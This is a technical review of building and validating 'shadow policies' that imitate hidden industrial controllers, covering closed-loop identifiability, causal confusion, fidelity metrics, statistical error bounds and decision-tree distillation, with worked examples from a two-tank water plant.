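Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*, worked out how much an outsider can learn about a loop without touching it. Their interest was in neuroscience, where researchers record a brain that is already regulating itself. They assumed a linear plant and a controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared effort. Over an unlimited time horizon, the best controller of this kind applies a fixed gain, u = −Kx, so the state evolves as

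x_{t+1} = (A − BK)x_t + noise

A describes how the plant behaves by itself, B describes how commands affect it, and K is the controller's gain. An observer who measures only the state can recover A − BK but not A, B and K separately. For example, with one variable and B = 1, a plant with A = 1.2 under a gain of 0.7 behaves exactly like a plant with A = 0.9 under a gain of 0.4, because A − BK is 0.5 in both cases.

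Recording the commands as well provides another equation. If B is known, the observer can then work out K, and from it A. This is the usual situation with a shadow policy, which is trained on recorded commands. Even then, the controller's goal remains ambiguous. Multiplying the weights on deviation and effort by ten leaves K unchanged, and Geadah and colleagues expect a family of different weightings to produce the same gain. A shadow policy might therefore predict commands well but fail to predict what the controller would do after a change to the plant, when the same goal would require a new gain.

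A known, finite horizon helps because the gain changes from step to step, so each step gives a new equation. In a simplified case, the researchers recovered the plant's dynamics and the weight on deviations from measurements of the state alone. The nearest industrial equivalent might be a batch process whose controller plans towards a fixed end time.

#### Adding variety, and how far it goes

The direct remedy is to disturb the loop on purpose. Boroujeni and colleagues add a varied signal d to the command, so the plant receives u = d + K(y), where K(y) is the controller's own output. Anyone training a shadow policy on this data must first subtract d from the recorded command, or the model will be fitted to d as well as to the controller's output. Changing the set point is often easier, because operators already have permission to do it.

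The disturbance has to be small enough for the plant to tolerate. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) designs probing signals that keep the output's movement within a set limit. It also proves that, for a class of linear plants under a known controller, a sufficiently rich probe always makes the plant identifiable. No probe is needed if the controller is complex enough relative to the plant or responds with enough delay.

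Some parts of a system stay hidden whatever inputs are tried. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) studies linear systems that cannot be told apart by any choice of input. In a simple case, a variable starts at zero and is unaffected by the input or any other variable. It stays at zero, so its effect on the rest of the system never appears in the data. A hidden controller may contain something similar, such as a routine for a failed sensor, which no change of set point will trigger.

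If engineers may not disturb the plant, they can search the archive for start-ups, trips, maintenance days and changes of set point, which are likely to be more informative than months of steady running. Barbeau and colleagues' proxies performed poorly when their training data covered only a period with the pump off, and improved sharply once the data included a complete cycle. Engineers can also calculate which combinations of readings never varied in the log. In the sealed vessel, the combination that never varied is (2, −1). When the live plant's readings change in that direction, the shadow policy's prediction is a guess, and it seems wise to suppress the alarm or label it as unreliable.

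### Inputs the observer never receives

Suppose the pump controller also reads the electricity tariff, and starts the pump at 50 per cent when power is cheap. The archive records the time of day but not the tariff. If power is always cheap at night, a shadow policy can learn to start the pump at 50 per cent at night and predict every command correctly. If the supplier then moves the cheap hours to the afternoon, the shadow policy will be wrong both at night and in the afternoon, even though the controller hasn't changed.

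*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of hidden variable. The first, such as the tariff, is available to the controller but not to the imitator. The second is noise that neither measures but that affects both the plant's state and the command. For example, a dip in the supply voltage might slow the pump and distort an analogue command signal at the same time.

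In both cases, the log shows which commands accompanied a given set of readings, but the engineer may want to know how the command would change if someone set the state to a chosen value. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes between these two relationships. They can differ when hidden context influences both the readings and the commands. The recorded relationship is often enough for a monitor, as long as the hidden context keeps behaving as it did during training. Predicting what the controller would do in a new situation requires knowing how the command responds when the state is set.

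Giving the model every signal in the archive can make the imitation worse. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the example of a walking robot whose expert controller receives the orientation of the torso, which the imitator lacks. If the imitator uses every other available signal, this can create a false link between hidden causes and the expert's actions.

A model of the water plant's controller could fail in a similar way. Suppose the controller receives a signal showing whether a large outlet valve is open, and starts the pump early when it is. The archive doesn't record the valve's position, but it does record how fast the level is falling. In those records, the level has fallen fast only when the valve was open, so the model learns to predict an early start whenever the level falls fast. If a leak then makes the level fall fast while the valve is closed, the model predicts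 an early start, but the controller waits until 30 per cent as usual.

The best remedy is to record the missing signal. If that isn't possible, past readings can sometimes stand in for it, as when the last few hours of pumping reveal which tariff applies. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses history to handle the hidden noise. It assumes that the noise adds to the command and that its influence disappears after a known number of steps. Records older than that still carry information about the present state but none about the present noise, so they can help separate the two. The thesis notes that the expert's policy generally cannot be identified without further assumptions. Engineers with an old PLC may have little basis for choosing the number of steps.

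A simple way to check for missing inputs is to search the log for pairs of rows with nearly identical inputs and clearly different commands. If there are many such pairs away from any switching threshold, the model probably lacks either a signal or some memory, and a larger network won't help. But the check finds only missing inputs that changed during logging and that nothing else in the log revealed. In the first tariff example it would find nothing, because the time of day perfectly identifies the cheap hours.

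### Copying the last command

The rule "repeat the last command" can score higher than a model that has learned something about the controller. In a log of 200 samples with two switches, the rule scores 99 per cent but misses both switches. A model that has learned the thresholds but switches three samples early each time makes six errors and scores 97 per cent. Any report of a shadow policy's accuracy should therefore include the repeat-last-command score and a separate score for the moments when the command changes.

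#### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain copying as a case of a wider problem. Their example is a model that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light there comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking very well from the light, but the light is an effect of braking, so when the model itself drives, it never starts to brake. Covering the dashboard removes information and makes the driving better. *Causal confusion* is the name for this kind of mistake, where a model relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

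One test of the idea used two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, with the expert's previous action added to some models' inputs. With or without this addition, the models reached almost zero error on held-out data from the expert. When put in control, the models with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed completely. In Pong, the model with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

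The same pattern appeared in an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a model drove a car in a realistic video game. Giving the model the car's recent path improved its score on held-out data (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when it drove, it went about half as far as the model without that information and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4.

De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. They first train one network to work with any subset of the inputs by randomly hiding some of them during training. Then they identify the right subset, either by asking the expert about states where the subsets disagree or by letting the network act and measuring its reward. On the two control tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes. In the Atari games, asking the expert did not work. Neither method is usually available for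 a hidden controller in live service.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe a method that needs neither rewards nor queries. It varies each run's starting state and uses the results to decide which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert. The method could suit a batch process, which restarts many times a year, better than a plant that runs continuously.

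#### Copycat policies

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, expect a model to copy the expert's previous action when the expert's actions change slowly and the inputs reveal the last one. The model need not receive that action directly, since two successive camera images may be enough to work it out.

Researchers trained imitators for six simulated robots, giving them only the two latest sets of joint positions as input. To detect whether the imitators were copying their earlier actions, they measured how well a separate network could predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. The imitator was more predictable than the expert in all six cases. For the one-legged Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitator. Some imitators of the running robot HalfCheetah never moved,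 because they started at rest and kept repeating that.

Their remedy adds a second network, trained to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal representation. The imitator is trained to prevent this, so it discards information about the previous action except where that information helps predict the next one. A further penalty limits the total information in the representation. On Hopper, the full method raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert.

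But the remedy made prediction worse. Without the further penalty, it raised the reward on Hopper from 293 to 683, while the squared error in predicting the expert's next action grew about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095. Engineers who want a replacement controller may accept that, but it is a serious drawback in a shadow policy.

#### What later work has found

Newer and larger models still have this problem. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a drone policy on about 5.5 million frames of an expert flying through simulated forests. On held-out frames, the policy's median error in predicting the next velocity command was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of its 60 missions.

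Lee found the cause by swapping inputs. Replacing the last command with one from another frame changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the destination changed it by 0.01. The policy was hardly using the camera image. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy copied the drone's measured velocity instead. DAgger raised the success rate to 21 per cent. Further rounds did no better, including attempts to remove inputs, blank them at random and give more weight to moments when the command changes. Giving those moments more weight is therefore worth trying but may not solve the problem.

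The swap test is particularly useful for shadow policies because it needs only the model and the log. For the pump, an engineer can keep the recorded status at "off", lower the level from 60 to 25 per cent, and check that the prediction changes to "on".

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They conclude that, apart from querying the expert, which is burdensome, each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. They also describe a shortcut that no amount of data removes. They wanted a small model to learn the difference between a robot's planned action and a human operator's correction. They prove that if the model receives the planned action as an input, this is the same problem as learning the operator's whole action from scratch, so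 they withheld the planned action. On a real socket-insertion task, the complete method raised the success rate from 10 to 53 per cent with two hours of human data.

Training the shadow policy to predict the change in the command, u_k − u_{k−1}, instead of the command itself does not prevent copying if u_{k−1} is still among the inputs. Guo and colleagues prove that the two problems then have the same best solutions. A model that always predicts "no change" is equivalent to one that always repeats the previous command.

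#### Why copying matters to a monitor

Copying the last command harms a model that takes control, and it also makes a shadow policy useless as a monitor, even though the shadow policy always receives the real controller's last command. If someone tampers with the controller so that the pump stays off at 25 per cent, the copycat predicts "off" because the last command was "off", and the residual stays at zero.

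Even a perfect copy of the pump rule can miss tampering. Suppose an attacker stops the pump at 60 per cent while the tank is filling. The copy predicts "on", which produces a mismatch for one sample. At the next sample it receives the status "off" and, because the level is above 30 per cent, correctly predicts that the pump will stay off. An alarm that requires a mismatch to last ten seconds will not sound.

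The pump's status can't be left out, because between 30 and 90 per cent the rule depends on it. But the shadow policy could use its own last prediction in place of the real command. After the attack at 60 per cent, it would keep predicting "on" until the level reached 90, and the residual would last long enough to set off the alarm. Its mistakes would also last longer. If an operator stops the pump by hand for a good reason, its predictions may differ from the controller's commands until the level next crosses a threshold.

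## Measuring how faithful the imitation is

*Fidelity* is how closely a shadow policy's commands match the hidden controller's. It depends on both the model and the test inputs. For example, weighted training made the converter network built by Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues more accurate on recorded operation but less accurate over the full range. A fidelity figure therefore means little without a description of the test inputs.

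*One-step fidelity* is how closely the shadow policy matches each of the hidden controller's commands while the hidden controller runs the plant. Engineers can measure it from a log. *Closed-loop fidelity* is how similarly the plant behaves when the shadow policy runs it instead. Measuring that usually takes a simulator.

### Scoring single commands

For discrete commands, the usual measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of test samples on which the model and the controller give the same command. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, write it as

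F = (1/|S|) Σ_{s∈S} 1{π̂(s) = π(s)}

where S is the set of test states, π is the original policy and π̂ is the imitation. The term in the sum is 1 if the two commands match and 0 if they don't.

Every sample has the same weight, so long quiet periods dominate the result. Suppose a week's log from the two-tank water plant has one row per second, 604,800 in all, and the pump starts 14 times and stops 14 times. Three models might score as follows:

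| Model | Wrong rows | Agreement rate | Switches predicted on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last command | 28 | 99.995% | 0 of 28 |
| Starts the pump at 28 per cent instead of 30 | 14 | 99.998% | 14 of 28 |
| Has both thresholds right, but is wrong for an hour after a power cut | 3,600 | 99.405% | 28 of 28 |

The third model is probably the best monitor, although it has the lowest agreement rate. Any agreement rate for this plant should appear beside the trivial baseline in the first row. For a controller that changes its command often, always predicting the most common command may be the harder baseline to beat.

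Scoring the switches separately requires care with timing. Engineers may want to accept predictions that are a second or two off, but if they accept late ones, a model that just repeats the controller's last command will get a perfect score, because it follows every switch one row late. To prevent this, they can accept early predictions but not late ones, or give the model its own last prediction as an input instead of the recorded command. They should also count the predicted switches that the controller never makes, because a model that constantly flickers between "on" and "off" will match every real switch.

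*Top-k agreement* is the share of samples on which the controller's command is among the k commands the model rates most probable. It suits controllers with many commands, several of which may be reasonable at once. With only two commands, top-2 agreement is always 100 per cent. Even with 18 commands, if the controller mostly uses three of them, any model that always ranks those three highest will have a high top-3 score.

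Some controllers choose randomly between commands, so even a perfect imitation will sometimes disagree with them. If a controller steers left 70 per cent of the time in some state and right otherwise, the best single prediction is left, which is correct 70 per cent of the time. A perfect copy that chooses independently agrees only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A better measure compares the probabilities, for example by their *total-variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. This distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two policies never choose the same command.

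For continuous commands, the *mean absolute error* averages the size of the residual, and the *worst-case error* is the largest residual in the test. Suppose a valve command runs from 0 to 100, and a model is off by 0.1 on 999 samples and by 50 on one. The mean error is about 0.15, which looks excellent, but the worst-case error is 50.

*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that imitates a model predictive controller, which sets the motor torque in a power tool for tightening bolts. The network's mean torque error was 0.093 per cent of the output range. But in about 2 per cent of 35,000 simulated trajectories, the error reached 2 per cent of the range at some step, more than twenty times the mean.

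The worst-case error doesn't show how often large errors occur. It can grow but never shrink as a test gets longer, so comparing two models requires tests of equal length. It can also exaggerate small timing errors when the controller jumps between extremes. If a model predicts such a jump one sample early, its worst-case error is the whole range of the command, even if the timing would make no difference to the plant.

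### Scoring the closed loop

Unlike a one-step test, a closed-loop test lets the model's errors accumulate. But feedback can also hide errors, since a controller whose gain is slightly too low may still hold a tank near its target.

For plants that cycle, it is better to compare the lengths of the cycles and the highest and lowest tank levels than to compare the levels second by second. Suppose the real pump cycle takes 12 hours and the cycle under the shadow policy takes two minutes longer. After 180 cycles, or about three months, the two are six hours apart, and one tank is filling while the other drains. A second-by-second comparison would make the imitation look like a failure, although it runs the plant almost exactly as the original does.

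A network that imitates a controller faithfully in closed-loop simulation may do so less faithfully on the real plant. In simulation, the wrench network kept an internal spring close to its target angle of 0.2 radians at each impact, but on a real wrench the angle settled at about 0.16. Benazet and colleagues think the likely cause is a slight mismatch between the simulation and the hardware.

### How many samples are enough

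Suppose a model makes no mistakes on n independent test samples. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the upper bound on p at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 samples, the bound is about 0.1 per cent.

When the model does make some mistakes, a common tool is *Hoeffding's inequality*. If each of n independent samples is scored 0 or 1, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured rate by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). For a margin of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence,

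n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 15,000

This is the one-sided version, which guards only against underestimating the error rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples, or about 60,000.

Hoeffding's inequality is valid for any error rate, but it is very loose when errors are rare. Applied to the 3,000 faultless samples, it gives an upper bound of 2.2 per cent instead of 0.1. An exact binomial calculation is nearly always the better choice for a good imitation.

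Both bounds assume that the engineers finalised the model before the test. If they try 20 models on the same 3,000 samples and report one that made no mistakes, the upper bound roughly doubles, to 0.2 per cent.

#### Rows are not independent samples

Consecutive control samples are far from independent. Neighbouring rows are nearly alike, so a model that is wrong on one will often be wrong on the next for the same reason. If the correlation between errors on neighbouring rows is ρ and fades geometrically with distance, n rows give about as much information about the error rate as

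n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.99, a day's 86,400 rows count as about 430. The 15,000 independent samples in the Hoeffding example would then take about 35 days to collect.

Errors at the thresholds are even harder to measure, because a pump that switches four times a day takes more than two years to produce 3,000 switches. Even then, the switches may be nearly identical, made at the same two levels in the same conditions.

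#### States outside the sample

A bound applies only to situations drawn the same way as the test samples, so it doesn't cover states that never appear in the log, however long the log is.

Rare situations are a problem even when the log includes them. An error rate of 0.1 per cent is almost nine hours in a year of continuous running. If the plant spends less time than that in emergencies, a model could be wrong throughout every one of them and still meet a 0.1 per cent bound. The only remedy is to test start-ups, trips and emergencies as separate groups, each with its own sample size, which will usually be small.

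### Validating whole trajectories

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, dealt with the dependence between neighbouring steps by treating a whole trajectory as one sample. They designed an MPC that would keep the plant stable and within its limits even if every command were wrong by up to η, then trained a neural network to imitate it.

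During validation, the network controlled a simulated plant from randomly drawn starting states, and the MPC's command was also computed at every step. A trajectory passed only if the two commands never differed by more than η before the plant reached a safe region around its target. The starting states were drawn independently, so the pass/fail results were independent too.

If a share μ̃ of p trajectories passes, the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives

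μ ≥ μ̃ − √(ln(2/δ) / (2p))

with confidence 1 − δ, where μ is the true chance that a random trajectory passes.

The test plant was a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, and the command set the flow of coolant. The tolerance η was 0.0051 on a scale from 0 to 2, about 0.25 per cent of the range. The network learned from 1.6 million samples of the MPC's commands. Of 34,980 test trajectories, 99.87 per cent passed. The margin at 99 per cent confidence is 0.87 percentage points, so at least 99 per cent of trajectories from such starting states should stay stable and within the limits. The procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC.

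The network was probably better than this guarantee. About 45 trajectories failed, which by an exact binomial calculation puts the true failure rate below about 0.2 per cent, also at 99 per cent confidence.

The procedure has a fixable flaw. When a network fails validation, the method adds trajectories and tests it again, up to a maximum, then retrains it if it still fails. The stated confidence is correct only for a single test of a size chosen in advance. A poor network is more likely to pass by luck if it gets several attempts, so the calculation needs to correct for the number of attempts.

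Engineers usually can't find out what a hidden controller would have done in the states that the network reached. They can still apply the pass-or-fail rule to recorded runs under the original controller, which tests worst-case one-step fidelity. 459 independent runs without a failure are enough to show a pass rate of at least 99 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. That is about 15 months of data for a batch process with one run a day. But passing this test doesn't provide Hertneck and colleagues' stability guarantee, which depends on knowing that the original controller tolerates errors up to η.

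#### What has followed

Later work has mostly changed what counts as a pass. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) uses a single error budget for a robot arm, which has to cover both the mismatch between the arm and its mathematical model and the imitation's error. The researchers say it is difficult to guarantee a given error for every possible input, especially with deep networks, so they also rely on Hoeffding's inequality.

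The test can be hard to pass. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a review, describes a 2020 study in which the criterion was hard to meet at high probability levels, but the controller worked well in practice and ran 200 times as fast as the original. Benazet and colleagues required a pass rate of at least 97 per cent, and the wrench network narrowly met it, with a lower bound of 97.12 per cent at 99 per cent confidence.

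Other researchers use the same statistics to measure performance. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) scores each trajectory on whether the plant is stable and whether it respects its limits, weighting the two equally by default. Averaging them can hide a serious fault. With equal weights, a policy that always respects the limits but is unstable in half its runs gets the same score as one that is always stable but breaks a limit in half its runs.

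*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) bounds how often the system applies the network's proposals and how much the running cost differs from the MPC's. It counts an episode that either controller fails to complete as the largest possible cost difference. This is a sensible rule for any closed-loop test, because leaving out failed runs would make an unreliable imitation look better.

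Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the statistical test with a deterministic bound. They use *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Let L_MPC and L_NN be the constants for the controller and the network, and let the network's error at every training point be at most ε_D. For a state x and a nearby training point x*, the error at x is then at most

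(L_MPC + L_NN) · ‖x − x*‖ + ε_D

The first part limits how much the difference between the two commands can grow from x* to x, and the second is the error at x*. If both constants are 2 and the training error is 0.01, keeping the total at or below 0.05 requires a training point within 0.01 of every state. In one dimension, 50 evenly spaced points would cover the range from 0 to 1. In four dimensions, a regular grid would need 50⁴, or 6.25 million, points if distance is measured as the largest difference in any one variable.

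The bound holds only if x and x* lie in a region where the controller's command changes smoothly, and Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense data alone does not guarantee that they do. A controller that switches a pump from off to on has no finite Lipschitz constant at the threshold. If the controller is hidden, engineers also can't choose the training points and would have to guess L_MPC from the log. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes the general trade-off in which statistical error bounds give probabilistic guarantees, while Lipschitz bounds give deterministic ones under suitable assumptions.

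### Agreement is not performance

How well an imitation does the task can't be judged only by how closely it matches the original. In Atari games, Qian and Zhao found close imitations that played badly and poor imitations that played well. They trained agents with three reinforcement-learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) and then built simpler policies that people could understand.

The method reduces each game image to 16 numerical features and estimates how much each feature contributes to the agent's choice. It then looks for boundary states, where the agent is close to switching between two actions, and queries the agent for its action in each one. The simple policies learn from these actions. Each agent had only 36 boundary states in MsPacman, which has nine actions, and 153 in RoadRunner, which has 18.

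In MsPacman, a logistic regression agreed with the PPO agent 82.9 per cent of the time but scored poorly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree agreed with the DQN agent only 54.7 per cent of the time and scored higher than the agent itself.

Two things could explain results like these. Most moments in a game don't matter much, so a policy can agree on five moves out of six and lose because of the sixth. Some actions also have nearly the same effect, such as moving left with or without pressing "fire", and confusing them lowers agreement while barely changing the game. How much an agreement score means also depends on the baseline. If an agent chose one action 80 per cent of the time, a policy that always chose it would reach 80 per cent agreement and play badly.

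Neither imitation would make a good shadow policy, because the first would disagree with an unchanged controller on about one in six commands and the second, despite its higher score, on almost half.

### A surrogate for language-model agents

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, tested an imitation on held-out data, on the states that arise in operation, and by letting it control the system. The policy they imitated was a commercial language model. They could not see its inner workings but could query it as often as they liked.

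In their simulation, 17 agents move around a circle. For each agent at each step, the language model reads a text description of where the others are relative to that agent and chooses whether it should advance, stay or move back. The model has no memory of earlier steps and no instruction to synchronise. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to the model, so the researchers tried to replace the model with a fitted *surrogate* that predicts the probabilities of the three actions.

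The surrogate receives numerical features of the other agents' positions but no text, so it cannot account for changes in the model's behaviour caused by wording. The researchers described the same positions in three formats: a summary of six numbers, and two histograms with different labels. On 48 fixed arrangements of the agents, the average total-variation distance between the model's responses to different formats was 0.344. Repeating the same query in a second batch gave a distance of 0.092, roughly the measurement noise. The researchers therefore trained a separate surrogate for each format.

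#### Three tests

Ezaki and colleagues first tested whether a surrogate could predict the model's responses to artificial arrangements it had not trained on. They held out whole arrangements, because repeated responses to one arrangement would otherwise have appeared in both the training and the test data. They compared the histogram surrogates with a baseline that used only the number of other agents. All three surrogates met the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

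In the second test, the researchers checked whether the training data covered the arrangements that arise when the agents interact. They looked for similar training examples and checked whether the model had responded consistently to them. Both histogram surrogates failed. For one, none of the 36 arrangements examined had adequate support. For the other, only 5.3 per cent of 1,430 did, although all 1,430 had an exact match in the training data by the researchers' distance measure. Arrangements could fail despite close matches because the model's responses to those matches often disagreed. The researchers could not tell whether the disagreement came from a missing feature, noise or a change in the commercial model. They stopped work on both surrogates after this test.

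The third test compared a new run, in which a frozen surrogate controlled all the agents, with a run under the language model from the same starting positions. Only the surrogate for the six-number summary reached this test, and it needed a revision first.

#### The error and the revision

The researchers found the problem by replaying arrangements from the language model's own runs. On 30 of these, the language model always moved, but the surrogate gave staying an average probability of 0.132. The surrogate was right to predict staying when the other agents formed two equal groups on opposite sides of the circle, because the language model mostly stayed there. But the language model began to move again when the imbalance between the groups was as small as 0.02. The surrogate probably blurred this sharp boundary by averaging over as many as 32 similar training examples.

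The revised surrogate first checks whether the arrangement is almost perfectly balanced. If it is, the surrogate uses one predictor. Otherwise, it uses a second predictor based on only the six nearest examples. On the same 30 arrangements, the average probability of staying fell to 0.033.

The researchers then froze the revised version and compared both versions with the language model in 44 new runs, which took 55,600 model calls. The runs had 9 or 17 agents and used new settings for how far each action moved an agent, including negative ones that reversed its direction. The revision reduced the average error in the share of agents moving by 0.057 (95 per cent interval 0.035 to 0.080) and in the probability of staying by 0.061 (0.037 to 0.084). The error in the agents' final alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.013 (0.004 to 0.023).

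These intervals correctly treat each run as one sample, since the thousands of calls within a run depend on one another. They are good evidence that the revision helped on average, although it did not improve every measure in every condition. They are weaker evidence that the surrogate can replace the language model, because each figure measures improvement over the first version rather than how much error remains.

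## Imitations that people can read

Even when a neural network closely matches a controller, engineers may not be able to state the rule it follows. Some researchers therefore imitate controllers with decision trees or short programs. A reviewer can check the rules one at a time and question any that look wrong. Verification software, which tries to prove that a controller never does something dangerous, also works much better on a small tree than on a large network.

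In the two-tank water plant, the pump rule is a decision tree with three tests. An engineer who expected the pump to start at 20 per cent would see at once that the tree starts it at 30. A network trained on the same log would spread that threshold over many weights.

### What counts as readable

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure readability without human readers. They use the time a computer takes to compute one action to estimate the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size to estimate the effort of reading all of it. To make the comparison fair, they first write every policy in plain Python. One policy, for a car that must climb out of a valley, becomes three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity, and the program picks the action with the largest sum.

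A large tree takes a long time to read in full, but each decision follows only one path through it. Kohler and colleagues copied neural-network controllers into about 40,000 trees, linear formulas and small networks, and found that no type was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of simplicity and reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree gave the best balance for the video game Pong. None of the copies could solve Seaquest, a game with 180 state variables.

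A short tree is still hard to understand if its inputs mean nothing to the reader. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, copied game-playing networks into trees whose inputs were 16 numbers that a neural network computed from the screen. One path in the Ms. Pac-Man tree checks that feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, then chooses action 7. A reader can follow this path but can't tell whether it is sensible. Their tree for the spacecraft starts by testing the vertical velocity, and an engineer can judge whether that test makes sense.

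### VIPER

Much of this work builds on VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward to expect if the controller takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. Let V(s) be the reward to expect if it follows its usual policy from the start. The weight of a state is

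w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

which is the cost of taking the worst possible action there. Suppose the reward for the pump controller measures how reliably the upper tank supplies its customers. With the tank at 60 per cent and filling, Q might be 100 for "on" and 99 for "off", so the weight is 1. At 5 per cent, Q might be 95 for "on" and 20 for "off", which gives a weight of 75.

VIPER combines this weighting with the DAgger loop. Each round has three steps:

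1. Draw a training set from all the records so far, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight.
2. Fit a decision tree to this set with a standard algorithm.
3. Use the tree as DAgger's current model, and add the states it reaches and the original controller's answers to the records.

Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show why counting disagreements can mislead. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The original policy walks left and turns down a side passage just before the end, where it collects a reward of T. A copy that always walks left differs from the original only at the turn, but earns nothing. A copy that always walks right disagrees at almost every step but earns T − α, where α is less than 1. The second copy has the lower weighted loss because it gives up so little reward.

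The weighting also produced much smaller trees. For a perfect score in Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes and unweighted DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, they needed 127 and 3,459. These trees used the positions and movements of the ball and paddle rather than the raw image. Tree size also depends heavily on the task. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a cart, while a tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned about 96 per cent of the original's reward.

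The weighting can both help and hurt a shadow policy. In the corridor, the copy that always walks left predicts the original's actions far better, although it is useless as a replacement. A small tree weighted toward states where mistakes have serious consequences will make more mistakes in states where they matter less, and each of those could cause a false alarm.

The larger problem is that a hidden controller does not expose Q or V. Its log records what followed the command it sent, but not what would have followed a different one. When a network has no Q-function, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability it gives each action, but an old industrial controller sends only a single command, without probabilities. Like DAgger, VIPER also requires letting unfinished models control the system and querying the original controller.

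Engineers could choose the weights themselves, for example by counting each row with a nearly empty tank 50 times. This keeps the useful part of the idea, but the weights then depend on the engineers' view of what is dangerous.

### Trees built in 2026

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) copied a neural network that relieves overloaded power lines by changing how equipment is connected at substations. Their simulated grid had 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible actions. They recorded only states in which at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit. For each state, they drew three actions at random according to the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with different actions. They then trained a single decision tree and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 larger trees.

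The single tree had 100 leaves and a depth of 18. It chose the network's most probable action in 78.3 per cent of test states, and one of the network's three most probable actions in 99.9 per cent. The forest had 190,628 nodes, compared with the tree's 199, but scored only 63.3 and 93.8 per cent on the same two measures. The researchers think the forest blended conflicting answers, while the small tree kept the most common ones.

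The 78.3 per cent should be compared with a baseline, because the network used two of its actions far more than the rest. In the top three levels of the tree, one branch holds 89.6 per cent of the samples and leads to a single action, so a rule that always chose that action might also score well. The top-three figure cannot be calculated for a hidden controller, because it requires the controller's own ranking of the actions.

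A smooth command is harder to copy into a tree. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, imitated a network that balances a pole by pushing a cart with a continuously varying force. The right push depends on the pole's angle and angular velocity together, so the boundary between two responses runs diagonally across a chart of the two. A tree whose tests each use one variable can only approximate a diagonal with a staircase of small steps. The researchers therefore added one input, which they call pole urgency:

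urgency = θ + K_d · ω

where θ is the angle, ω is the angular velocity and K_d is a constant. A single test on urgency draws the diagonal line, and a tree of depth seven was enough. They also added noise to the original controller's actions during recording, so that the data included recoveries from near-falls.

The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs. But it could output only a limited set of forces, so it pushed rapidly back and forth where the original made small, smooth corrections. The paper reports a resulting swing of about ±0.5 radians, which must be a mistake, since a run ends in failure at ±0.209. In a shadow policy, the same coarseness would appear as a residual. If neighbouring leaves predict forces of 1.0 and 1.5, a healthy controller that sends 1.25 differs from either prediction by 0.25.

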